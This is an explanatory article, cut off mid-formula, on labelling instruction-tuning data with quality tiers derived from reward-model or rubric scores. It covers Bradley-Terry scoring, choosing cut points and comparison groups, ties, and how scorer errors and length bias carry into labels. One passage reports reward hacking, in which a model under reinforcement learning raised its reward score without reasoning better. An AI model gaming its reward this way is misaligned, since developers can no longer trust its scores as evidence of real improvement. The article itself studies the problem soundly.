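# Quality tiers from reward-model scores: labelling instruction-tuning data and setting the label at inference

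## Reward models, instruction tuning and quality labels

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large, mostly unsorted collection of it. Developers then train it on examples of requests and replies, so that it answers a question instead of, say, adding more questions. This second stage is called instruction tuning. Some of the example replies are careful, while others are curt or wrong. Quality labelling uses this variation. A separate model scores every reply, and the developer sorts the scores into a few ordered tiers and labels each example with its tier before training. Users can then include the top tier's label in a prompt in the hope of getting a top-tier answer.

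### What instruction tuning trains

An instruction-tuning set consists of pairs of prompts and responses. Software joins each pair into one string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, with special markers between the parts. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual three parts: a system message with standing instructions that the user normally does not see, the user's message, and the assistant's reply. A quality label can go in the system message, among other places.

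The training itself is next-token prediction, as in the first stage, with one change: only the tokens of the response count towards the loss. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write it as

$$L = -\frac{\sum_i \sum_j \log p(r_{i,j} \mid P_i, r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,j-1})}{\sum_i |R_i|}$$

where $P_i$ is the prompt of example $i$, $r_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of its response, and $|R_i|$ is the length of that response. At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that really came next, and training pushes that probability up. The prompt tokens still enter the network and influence every prediction, but the model gets no credit for predicting them. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) expresses the same thing as a multiplier on each token's loss, one for response tokens and zero for the rest. Practitioners call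 this masking the prompt.

Masking the prompt is a convention, but *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) includes prompt tokens in the loss as well. Chatterjee and colleagues gave prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights from 0 to 1, and trained 525 models from five base models and three datasets. The usual setting did not give the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the best setting beat it by a relative 6.55% on average. Some of that margin is luck, because the best of 35 settings was picked on the same benchmarks that measure the gain. The choice matters for labelling because the model takes a label in masked text as input but is not trained to predict it.

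The formula has no term for quality, so each token of a wrong answer counts as much in training as each token of a right one, and a long wrong answer counts more in total than a short right one.

### How a reward model gives a response a number

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Nobody knows the correct score for a response, so developers collect comparisons instead. Human annotators, or a carefully prompted language model, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. As *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes, the developer then adds a small linear layer to a language model, often the instruction-tuned one, to turn its internal state into a score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard method, which takes the score from the last token of the response and ignores the outputs at all earlier tokens.

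A formula from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry connects scores to choices. If two responses to prompt $x$ have scores $r(x, y_1)$ and $r(x, y_2)$, the Bradley-Terry model puts the chance that a judge prefers the first at

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. If the preferred response already leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 and training changes the scores little. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes its score up relative to the other much harder.

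The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and adding 5 to every score leaves every probability the same. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding 5 only to the scores for one prompt also leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't directly teach the reward model whether a response that scores 2 on a cooking question is better than one that scores 1 on a proof. The scores still rank one above the other, but no training comparison has corrected that ranking. An instruction-tuning set typically has one response per prompt, so sorting it by score relies on these untrained comparisons.

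Annotators often report how strongly they prefer a response, but the training data usually records only which one won. For Llama 2, Meta added the strength of preference to the reward model's loss as a margin that the gap between the two responses' scores had to exceed. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk as the models grew, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

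Some preference models compare responses instead of scoring each one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chat system, trains one model that scores each response separately and another that compares two responses and selects the better one. It uses the separate scores to guide reinforcement learning and both models to evaluate the result. A pairwise comparison alone is not enough to label data by quality tier, because each example needs its own score.

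### Language models that score by a rubric

The other common scorer is a general-purpose language model with written grading instructions, which needs no preference data or extra training. Recent work on labelling uses both kinds of scorer and does not always distinguish them by name. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its scorer as a "thinking reward model", but it is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, with a rubric in its prompt. The model marks writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and accuracy, and efficiency from 1 to 5, then gives an overall mark on the same scale. In one example, the question is how to determine statistically whether dogs are heavier than cats. The answer covers hypotheses, sampling and the choice of test, and it received 5 on every count. A simplified algebra fraction with an unspecified denominator received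 4, 3, 5, 5 and 4 on the five criteria, and 4 overall.

A rubric mark has a stated meaning, unlike a reward model's score of 1.4, and it applies to a single response on any topic. But with only five possible marks, many examples tie, and in a carefully selected set most of the marks can fall on one or two values. Cui and colleagues had this problem with instruction-tuning data, so they showed the judge two examples at a time and asked which would be more useful for training, with seven comparisons for each example. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts, which uses the same mathematics as a reward model but doesn't require training one. This gave every example a continuous score, and they cut the scores into five tiers by hand. Because the pairs came from anywhere in the dataset, the scores rest on comparisons between different prompts.

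Which type of scorer judges better changes over time. Lambert's textbook reports that prompted judges tend to trail trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a scorer picks the right response from several to the same prompt, and a labelling scheme requires more than that.

### One example from score to answer

Suppose an instruction-tuning set contains the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" and the response "Cold makes the starch in bread crystallise sooner, which firms up the crumb. Freeze it instead." A reward model gives the pair a score of 1.4. The developer splits the dataset by score into five tiers of equal size, with cut points at −1.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 2.0, so the pair falls in the fourth tier.

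Cui and colleagues name their five tiers in ordinary words, from "low" through "medium" to "high", and the fourth is "medium-high". The training text for the bread question then has "medium-high" in the system message, followed by the question and the response. Another example in the set, whose response is a single unhelpful line with a score of −1.6, gets "low" in the same place. Training goes on as before, with the loss on the response tokens only. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, write the loss for one example as

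$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, g, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

which is the instruction-tuning loss with one more item, the label $g$, among the things the model reads first.

After training, the developer sets the tier by keeping the word "high" in the system message. If a user then asks how to keep basil from wilting, the model produces the kind of response that followed "high" in training, and no reward model scores it. The model may never have seen a "high" answer about basil or any other herb, so it has to generalize from what distinguished "high" answers to other questions.

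Suppose that 30% of the training responses to questions of this kind explain a cause and 70% are one-liners, and that 60% of the explanations reached the top tier, against 10% of the one-liners. A model trained on these responses without labels learns to give an explanation 30% of the time. Top-tier explanations are 18% of all responses, and top-tier responses of both kinds are 25%, so a model trained with labels gives an explanation 72% of the time when the label is set to "high". If both kinds of response had reached the top tier equally often, the label would not change how often the model gives explanations, however well the training went. The label shifts the model between kinds of response already in the data, and only to the extent that the scorer scored them differently.

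Labelling is one of four common ways to use a score. Filtering keeps only the examples above a cut point and trains on them without labels. Weighting keeps every example but multiplies its loss by an amount that grows with its score. Labelling keeps every example at full weight and writes the tier into the text. Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed responses with new ones written by the model. The reward model scores these, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

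### Where the idea came from

Input labels predate large language models. In machine translation, Rico Sennrich and colleagues added an extra token to the source sentence in 2016 to control how polite the translation was. *Document Sub-structure in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), which uses the same method for topics, calls such tokens side constraints and notes that the system treats them like any other word.

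Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a language model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. They put a control code in front of each stretch of text to name its source, such as Wikipedia, a particular Reddit forum or Amazon reviews. The same opening words then led to an encyclopaedia entry or a horror story depending on the code. A user could also follow the code for reviews with a star rating, and *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), which presents a rival method, used high and low ratings to get positive and negative text out of CTRL. These ratings don't label the quality of the text, because the stars rate the product and a superbly written review can have a one-star rating.

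The idea of asking for a good outcome came from reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards. Standard methods predict the reward that each action will bring and choose accordingly. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, made the reward an input instead. The program takes any stretch of its past and adds up the reward it collected there. It then trains itself to produce the same actions in response to the command "get so much reward within so much time". Every stretch, even one of failure, is a correct example of some command, so a single run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples. To get good behaviour, the user asks for a high reward. Schmidhuber also described commands of the form "more than this much", and Li and colleagues train language models on similar goals.

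Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the method to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They wrote each recorded game or robot run as a sequence in which every action follows the current state and the reward still to come. At test time they set the total reward they wanted and subtracted each reward as it arrived. In one test, the program had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later, and the training data were 10,000 runs of random actions. A model trained only to imitate those runs succeeded 1.6% of the time, while one that was also given the reward still to come succeeded 94.6% of the time.

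Chen and colleagues also tested whether the label did anything that filtering could not. It did not on the key-and-door task, where imitating only the successful runs gave 95.1%. Results were also similar on simulated robots with plentiful data, where the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 and imitation of the best tenth averaged 56.7. The label did better where data were scarce. On the Atari game Breakout, with 1% of the available recordings, the labelled model scored 267.5, against 28.5 for imitation of the best tenth and 138.9 for imitation of everything, though the labelled model's three training runs varied widely. On another game, Qbert, imitation of everything scored slightly higher. They attribute the label's advantage to the model still being able to learn from mediocre runs, which a filter discards.

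Later versions replaced the reward with other descriptions of the outcome, such as future states, according to *DT-JEPA* (2026). Ximing Lu and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2022 with Quark, which repeatedly samples text from a model, scores it, sorts it into tiers and trains the model on the labelled text. Li and colleagues score and sort a fixed dataset once, before training, and Cui and colleagues do the same at every stage from the first pretraining run to instruction tuning.

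Labelling reward is simpler for language than for games, because a response gets its whole score at the end. The reward still to come is therefore the same at every token, and one label at the start can replace the running count. However, the reward in Breakout is the game's own score, whereas a response's score is another model's estimate, which can be wrong even though training on the label treats it as fact.

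## Turning reward scores into tiers

A reward model gives each example in an instruction-tuning set a numeric score, such as 1.4 or −0.3, and tiering replaces that score with one of a few words. The code for this is short, but deciding which examples to rank against each other is hard, because reward-model training doesn't put the scores for different prompts on one scale.

### The procedure

1. Run the scorer once on every prompt and response, and keep the scores at full precision.
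2. Choose the comparison group, which is the set of examples that compete with each other for tiers. It can be the whole dataset, one task, one language or the responses to a single prompt.
3. Rank the examples in each group from the lowest score to the highest.
4. Cut the ranking at chosen positions, for example after each fifth of the examples.
5. Give examples with equal scores the same tier.
6. Store the score at each cut point, together with the group it belongs to and the exact version of the scorer.

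If $G_i$ is the comparison group of example $i$ and $s_i$ is its score, its position in the ranking is

$$u_i = \frac{\text{number of examples in } G_i \text{ with a score of at most } s_i}{\text{number of examples in } G_i}$$

and its tier is 1 plus the number of cut positions below $u_i$. With cuts at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, an example at position 0.73 lands in the fourth of five tiers.

Under this formula, examples with the same score have the same position and so get the same tier, which makes the tiers slightly unequal. Splitting tied examples at random keeps the tiers equal but gives different labels to examples with the same score. The choice hardly matters for reward-model scores, which have many decimal places and seldom tie, but it matters a great deal for rubric marks from 1 to 5.

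With the stored cut points, the developer can label new data without ranking everything again, and can check which tier a finished model's answers reach. But a cut point chosen on one dataset can select a very different share of another. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) set a threshold that kept the top 30% of responses in one part of HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness. For five of six reward models, the same threshold kept 26% to 35% of the other part, but 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2, a later dataset of the same kind. Retraining the reward model can also change the share in each tier, because its scores have no natural zero.

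### Where to put the cut points

Equal-sized tiers give every label the same number of training examples, so a five-way split of 100,000 examples gives each label 20,000. The labels are then only relative, and the best fifth of a bad dataset gets the same label as the best fifth of a good one.

A developer might instead use fixed score thresholds, for example labelling everything above 2 "high". The label keeps its meaning as the dataset grows, provided that the scorer stays the same, but the size of each tier depends on the data. When Cui and colleagues scored a corpus of computer code from 1 to 5 with their rubric, only about 3.5% of it got a 5. At that rate, a dataset of 100,000 examples would have about 3,500 in the top tier, and a model would have to learn what the top label means from those alone.

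Cui and colleagues cut their pairwise scores at the 10th, 30th, 60th and 85th percentiles, which gives tiers of 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15% from the bottom up. They did not tune these cuts against benchmark results. Keeping the end tiers small reserves the extreme labels for clearer cases but leaves fewer examples of each to learn from. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 15% of examples average 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.40 for the top 20% and 2.2 for the top 3.5%.

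Any cut also separates similar examples. *T-SHIRT* (2025) points out that an example can clear a fixed threshold while its close neighbours fall below it, and this weakness motivates the paper's method for filtering instruction data. Percentile cuts have the same problem, since an example just under the 85th percentile is practically as good as one just over it.

Tiers with equal numbers of examples can have very different numbers of tokens. Suppose 3,000 examples are split into three equal tiers, and the responses average 100 tokens in the lowest, 200 in the middle and 600 in the highest. The top tier then has 67% of the response tokens and the bottom tier 11%. The training loss averages over tokens, so two thirds of it comes from text with the top label. A developer can instead give each tier an equal share of the tokens, as *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula,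 Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) does because the cost of training depends on tokens. In this example, the lowest tier would then hold 2,000 examples and the other two 500 each. The top label would account for a third of the loss, but with half as many prompts as before. Since the model must learn what the label means across many different requests, the number of examples matters as well as the number of tokens.

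### Why scores for different prompts need not be comparable

Because the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, any constant $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt drops out:

$$[r(x, y_1) + c(x)] - [r(x, y_2) + c(x)] = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

A reward model that adds 4 to the score of every mathematics answer and subtracts 3 from that of every poem therefore fits the preference data as well as one that does neither. It also performs equally well on any benchmark that compares responses to the same prompt. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition and concludes that a reward model is a proxy fitted to comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

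The proof leaves the constants free, but they may still carry information. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns about good answers to one question also affects its scores for others. To measure how useful the resulting scores are, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled 1,512 responses to 378 HelpSteer prompts and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest. Humans had rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. A random selection would average 2.83 on that scale, and a perfect one 3.73. Selections by six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, roughly half of the possible gain over random selection.

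About 90% of what they missed came from taking too many responses from some prompts and too few from others, and only about 10% from misordering the responses to a single prompt. The prompt's influence was even more suspicious on HelpSteer2, where between 34% and 64% of the variation in the reward models' scores was between prompts, while the human ratings showed practically no variation between prompts. If such data were ranked in one pool, a response's tier would depend heavily on which prompt it answers.

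Developers can change the reward model's training so that the constants are no longer free, but the way they do it matters. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, add a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\lambda \, (r(y_w) + r(y_l))^2$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two scores sum to zero, so it centres each pair on zero whether both responses are good or both are bad. This fixes the constants but doesn't make the scores comparable across prompts.

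A better anchor is the average human rating of the responses to each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical reward models with the correct averages, with averages shuffled between prompts, and without averages. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with correct averages selected responses that people had rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the model without averages, and 0.111 points higher than those selected by the model with shuffled averages. The direction was the same in all five pairs of training runs. However, the model without averages ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3% for the model with correct averages. A developer who chose a scorer for tiering by this benchmark accuracy would therefore have chosen the model that selected lower-rated responses.

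The remaining option is to compare responses to different prompts from the start. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory allows such comparisons, and that responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average, which should make the judgments more reliable. If average answer quality varies as much between prompts as individual answers vary around their prompt's average, the typical gap is 41% larger. The larger gap helps only if the judge can sensibly compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as an answer about bread and a proof.

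### Choosing the comparison group

*Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) shows how far reward scores can differ between tasks in real instruction data. It examines two open datasets, the Tulu 3 mixture, with about 912,000 examples, and SmolTalk, with just over a million. A language model sorted the examples into twelve task categories, and a reward model scored the examples that had a single question and answer.

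In Tulu, most of these scores fell between −6 and 6. Scores for mathematics and coding were almost all non-negative, with peaks between 1 and 3. Those for information seeking, reasoning and data analysis centred nearer to zero, and those for creative writing, advice and brainstorming had long tails reaching −12. In SmolTalk, coding scores were also almost all non-negative, but mathematics scores spread evenly around zero and the tails for the open-ended tasks stopped at about −7. A fixed threshold of zero would therefore put nearly all of Tulu's mathematics in the upper tiers, but only about half of SmolTalk's.

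The free constants probably aren't the cause of this. Djuhera and colleagues describe their score as the response's reward minus the reward of another model's answer to the same prompt, and this subtraction removes any constant that depends only on the prompt. The score still depends partly on how good the other model is at each task. If that model writes fine stories, an ordinary story in the dataset gets a negative score.

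The prompts also affect the scores. Responses to prompts that the annotating model labelled "excellent" mostly scored between 1 and 5, while responses to "very poor" prompts mostly scored between −11 and −7. In Tulu, 96% of the mathematics prompts had the "excellent" label, compared with 46% of the creative-writing prompts. Some of the score gap between tasks therefore comes from the prompts, and would remain even if every response were as good as its prompt allowed.

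To see how this affects tiers, suppose that four mathematics answers score 3.1, 2.4, 1.9 and 1.2, and four pieces of creative writing score 0.6, −0.4, −1.8 and −5.0. The table shows each response's tier, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), under three methods.

| Response | Score | Quartiles of all eight | Quartiles within each task | Quartiles of all eight after subtracting the task's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
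| Mathematics | 3.1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 2.4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 1.9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 1.2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Creative writing | 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Creative writing | −0.4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Creative writing | −1.8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Creative writing | −5.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With quartiles over all eight responses, every mathematics answer lands in the top two tiers and every piece of creative writing in the bottom two. The training data then contains no stories with the top label. If a user later asks for a top-tier story, the model has to extrapolate from the mathematics answers with that label, which might have numbered steps and a boxed result. Quartiles within each task put one response from each task in every tier.

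Ranking scores within each task removes differences between tasks in both level and spread, whereas subtracting each task's mean removes only the differences in level. The means are 2.15 for mathematics and −1.65 for creative writing, which is pulled down by the single score of −5.0. After the subtraction, creative writing takes both places in the top tier.

There is a further reason to rank within tasks, which applies to labelling and not to filtering. The model reads the prompt as well as the label, so it already knows whether it faces a mathematics problem or a story. If the prompt alone determined the tier, then

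$$p(y \mid x, g) = p(y \mid x)$$

for every example, where $g$ is the label. The label would then add nothing that the model could learn from. It can only teach something through the differences that remain among responses to similar prompts, and ranking within a task spends all of the tiers on those.

Ranking within a task also discards information about how good the task's answers are overall. If every story in the dataset is poor, with scores from −5 to −9, the top quarter still gets the top label, and the model learns to write poor stories when given that label. In the table, the mathematics answer that scored 1.2 may be sound, but it gets the lowest tier, the same tier as a story that scored −5.0.

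Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this kind of loss for the narrowest group, a single prompt. They generated twelve reference answers to each HelpSteer prompt, subtracted the average score of these answers from the scores of the original responses, and again kept the top 30%. The subtraction doesn't change the order of responses within a prompt, but the average helpfulness of the selection fell for all six reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. For the model with the largest loss, half of the selected responses changed, and the new ones had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used a separate part of the data to choose what fraction of the average to subtract, the chosen fraction was almost always zero.

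This is good evidence for keeping the raw scores when filtering a dataset, but weaker evidence about labels. A selection can improve by favouring prompts that tend to get good answers, and a labelled model learns little from that. People's ratings also differed between prompts in HelpSteer, so the prompt averages contained real information, which is almost absent from HelpSteer2. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models on data selected in the two ways and detected no difference between the models.

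Djuhera and colleagues had the opposite problem, a quality cutoff that reduced the share of some tasks. They sampled about 100,000 examples each from Tulu and SmolTalk and kept those with excellent prompts and high scores. For single exchanges, the cutoff was that group's median score. Information seeking made up 12% of the filtered data, compared with 25% in Tulu and 20% in SmolTalk. After training on the filtered data, Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, solved 48.8% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval, compared with 50.6% after training on the unfiltered Tulu sample and 52.4% after training on the SmolTalk one.

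They responded by lowering the cutoffs only for tasks where performance had dropped, which restored about 3,000 examples. HumanEval rose to 51.2% and the mathematics test GSM8K rose from 66.6% to 69.5%, while the average over all fourteen benchmarks rose only from 48.3% to 48.6%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so its gain amounts to four more problems solved. Labelling would keep every example, but if examples from all tasks were ranked together, the top tier would be unbalanced in the same way.

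Ranking within narrower groups has practical limits. Most instruction-tuning sets have one response per prompt, so ranking within a prompt requires generating and scoring extra answers, and the result depends on the model that writes them. Grouping by both task and language makes the groups small. About 1.1% of Tulu, or some 10,000 examples, is in Chinese. Splitting these across twelve tasks and four tiers leaves about 200 per cell on average, and far fewer in the rare tasks. In a group of 50, the cut for the top quarter has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the top tier could easily correspond to the best fifth or the best third instead.

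A developer can also rank within tasks but require a minimum score for the top label. With a minimum of zero, the best story in the table keeps the top label, while a task whose stories all score below −5 has no story with that label. This keeps the top label off low-scoring stories, but the model then has no example of what the label means for that task.

### When most of the scores are the same

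All of these methods need scores that differ, but carefully selected examples often get the same score. Developers have usually removed the worst examples already, and a scale with a fixed top can't separate the good ones that remain. Djuhera and colleagues had a language model score multi-turn conversations from 0 to 5. In both datasets, nearly 90% got a 5, about 8% got a 4, and the other 2% scored lower.

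No choice of cut points can turn those marks into five useful tiers, because 90% of the examples share the top mark. If tied examples stay together, the top tier contains 90% of the data. If the developer splits the ties at random to get equal fifths, the marks separate only the lowest tenth from the rest, and the labels in the upper four tiers are random. The model would then have no systematic difference to learn between "medium-low" and "high".

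The marks of 5 may have been correct. In one conversation, the user began with a vague request but clarified it in later turns and got a detailed, coherent answer. But the choice of scorer can make the bunching worse. Djuhera and colleagues had two language models judge prompt quality on the same 30,000 examples, and Qwen2-72B rated far more prompts "excellent" than Llama-3.3-70B did.

One remedy that takes little compute is to average the possible marks, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. A judge that puts 70% on a 5 and 30% on a 4 gives an expected mark of 4.7, which separates the example from one with a 95% chance of a 5. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored open models this way. For two closed models, they averaged ten sampled marks instead and still found ties in 27% and 36% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt.

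Cui and colleagues use pairwise comparisons instead of a fixed scale. Their judge sees two examples in random order and reasons about each before answering A, B or tie. Its instructions list four criteria: correctness, quality of reasoning, efficiency and difficulty of the problem. A Bradley-Terry fit then estimates each example's strength, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

Because the pairs come from the whole dataset, a constant added for a single prompt no longer cancels. Adding 2 to one example's strength changes its predicted result against every other example. The strengths are therefore comparable across prompts, unlike scores from ordinary reward-model training. Only adding the same constant to all strengths leaves the fit unchanged, and Cui and colleagues fix that constant by holding one strength at zero during the fit and then shifting the average to zero.

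Comparing examples in pairs takes a moderate amount of work. If each example appears in seven comparisons, a set of 100,000 examples needs 350,000 judgements, each covering two examples. Rubric marking would need 100,000 judgements, each covering one.

Cui and colleagues found that seven comparisons were enough for a stable ranking, but the estimated strength of any one example is still rough. Even if the opponents' true strengths were known and all equal to the example's own, seven results would leave a standard error of 0.76, which is the difference between an even contest and a 68% chance of winning. Many examples near a cut point must therefore be in the wrong tier. Examples that win all seven comparisons have no finite best estimate, because raising their strength always improves the fit. Percentile cuts avoid this problem, because such an example belongs in the top tier however large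 its estimated strength becomes.

The criteria also make the label depend on the difficulty of the prompt as well as the quality of the answer. The judge's instructions rank a correct solution to a hard problem above a correct solution to an easy one, so a flawless answer to a simple sum can be placed in a middle tier. This is sensible for finding valuable training examples, but less so for a label that a user will later attach to an easy question.

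The finer scores helped a little. On the one dataset where Cui and colleagues tried both methods, tiers from comparisons gave an average benchmark result 0.7 points higher than tiers from rubric marks.

### How many tiers

Sorting scores into tiers throws away the order within each tier. If the top tier starts at 2.0, responses scoring 2.1 and 6.0 get the same label. If scores follow a bell curve, though, even two equal tiers keep 64% of the variance when each score is replaced by its tier's average. Three tiers keep 79%, four keep 86%, five keep 90% and ten keep 96%. The five unequal tiers of Cui and colleagues keep 92%, the most that five tiers can keep, to the nearest percent.

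Going beyond about five tiers therefore gains little, and each further tier leaves fewer examples per label. With 100,000 examples, ten tiers leave 10,000 for each label and a hundred tiers leave 1,000. The model also has to learn the labels as separate words, and nothing in the training indicates that tier 63 lies between tiers 62 and 64.

Much of the variation in scores within a tier is noise. Suppose a scorer's output has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, which would be good, and both follow a bell curve. If the developer splits the data into a better and a worse half by score, 20% of the examples land in the wrong half. More tiers mean more cut points and so more misplaced examples, although most of them move by only one tier. With coarse tiers, a small change in a score has no effect unless it crosses a cut point.

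Di and colleagues have experimental evidence that coarse scores can work better than exact ones, though in a different kind of training. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write wrong but convincing solutions to mathematics problems, then trained another model to prefer correct solutions over these. Part of the first model's reward came from a reward model's score for its reasoning. Di and colleagues clipped this score to the range from −3.5 to 3.5 and rounded it to the nearest of eleven values, which lie half a point apart near the ends and a whole point apart in the middle. For example, a score of 2.7 becomes 2.5.

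They then compared versions of the method by the second model's average on five mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 33.28 before any of this training, 34.53 after training with bucketed scores, and 32.34 after training with raw scores. Training without the reward model gave 32.32, so the raw scores added almost nothing. Di and colleagues attribute the result to reward hacking, in which the model in training raises its reward score without reasoning any better. Raw scores reward every tiny increase, and bucketing removes most of those rewards.

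The result comes from a single base model, and almost half of the gain comes from two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 30 problems each. The explanation also applies poorly to labelling, because the responses in a labelled dataset exist before anyone scores them, and no model adjusts them to get a higher score. The reasons to use only a few tiers there are that the scores are noisy and each label needs enough examples.

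## How the scorer's errors and biases enter the labels

A label can only be as accurate as the score behind it. Random scoring errors raise some scores and lower others without any pattern, which weakens the top label by mixing ordinary answers in with the best ones. Systematic errors, such as inflated scores for long answers across the whole dataset, change what the label means. A larger dataset doesn't correct them, because the model learns the wrong pattern from more examples.

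### How often a label is right

Suppose scores and true quality are jointly normal (together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve) with a correlation of 0.7. If a developer gives the top label to the highest-scoring quarter of examples, about 60% of the examples with that label belong to the best quarter by true quality, 27% to the second, 11% to the third and 2% to the worst.

The table shows how the share of correct top labels depends on the correlation $\rho$ and the size of the top tier. The second column gives the chance that the scorer puts two randomly chosen examples in the right order, which is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$.

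| Correlation of score and quality | Pairs in the right order | Correct labels, top quarter | Correct labels, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 48% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 60% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 68% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 77% | 69% |

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models that agreed with human ratings on about 75% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. Human ratings also contain errors, so the scores' correlation with true quality may be somewhat higher.

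A model trained on such labels still learns to distinguish better answers from worse ones, but the tiers differ less in true quality. If scores have a correlation of 0.7 with true quality, the top quarter of examples by score averages 0.89 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, compared with 1.27 for a perfect scorer. Narrowing the top tier to a tenth of the data makes a larger share of its labels wrong but raises its average quality to 1.23. These calculations assume that the scorer is as accurate among the best answers as elsewhere.

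### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, found a scorer for which this assumption fails. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a checklist of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A smaller model checked each response against the list, and the score was the weighted share of criteria met. The test used pairs of responses from a weak model and pairs from a stronger one, with GPT-4.1's direct choice between the two responses as the correct answer. The checklist scores identified the better response in 66% of the weak model's pairs but only 40% of the stronger model's. Guessing would give 50%, but ties counted as errors, so many of the failures were probably ties.

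In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a diagnosis of a girl with eye pain, chills and double vision. Two strong responses both identified a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and called it an emergency, so they tied at 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then compared them and revised the checklist, adding, among other things, that the answer should call for an urgent scan. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. Revising checklists with four pairs of strong responses narrowed the gap between strong and weak pairs but did not close it, with the revised checklists reaching 49% on strong pairs and 69% on weak ones.

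These figures apply to checklists. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how accurately ordinary reward models rank strong responses, but they did use such models in reinforcement learning on medical questions. Adding a much stronger model's responses to the reward model's training data raised the win rate of the model trained with it from 26.8% to 30.7%, as judged by GPT-4.1, but left that model's score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, at 0.30. They suspect that the reward model had picked up superficial features of the strong responses. The result is indirect evidence that ordinary reward models have the same weakness.

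Mathematical analysis also shows that errors in scoring the best responses do the most damage in reinforcement learning, where the probability of a response grows exponentially with its score. Labelling ignores the order within the top tier, so these errors matter only when they put an example on the wrong side of the top cut point.

Scorer errors are a reason to avoid a very narrow top tier, like the 3.5% of code that got the highest mark from Cui and colleagues' rubric. If a scorer's ranking within its top quarter doesn't reflect quality, its top 5% are no better on average than the next 20%. A developer who gives the top label only to that 5% loses four fifths of the top-labelled examples without raising their average quality, and may be selecting for length or formatting instead. A safer rule is to place the top cut point no higher than where people still rate the examples above it better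 than those just below it.

### How a bias becomes part of the label

Suppose that 250 of 1,000 training responses are long, and that the top tier holds 250 responses, of which 150 are long. Long answers are then 25% of the data but 60% of the top tier. A long answer has a 60% chance of getting the top label (150 of 250), while a short one has a 13% chance (100 of 750). For a prompt $x$, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a long answer when the user sets the top tier:

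$$\frac{p(\text{long} \mid x, \text{top})}{p(\text{short} \mid x, \text{top})} = \frac{p(\text{long} \mid x)}{p(\text{short} \mid x)} \times \frac{p(\text{top} \mid x, \text{long})}{p(\text{top} \mid x, \text{short})}$$

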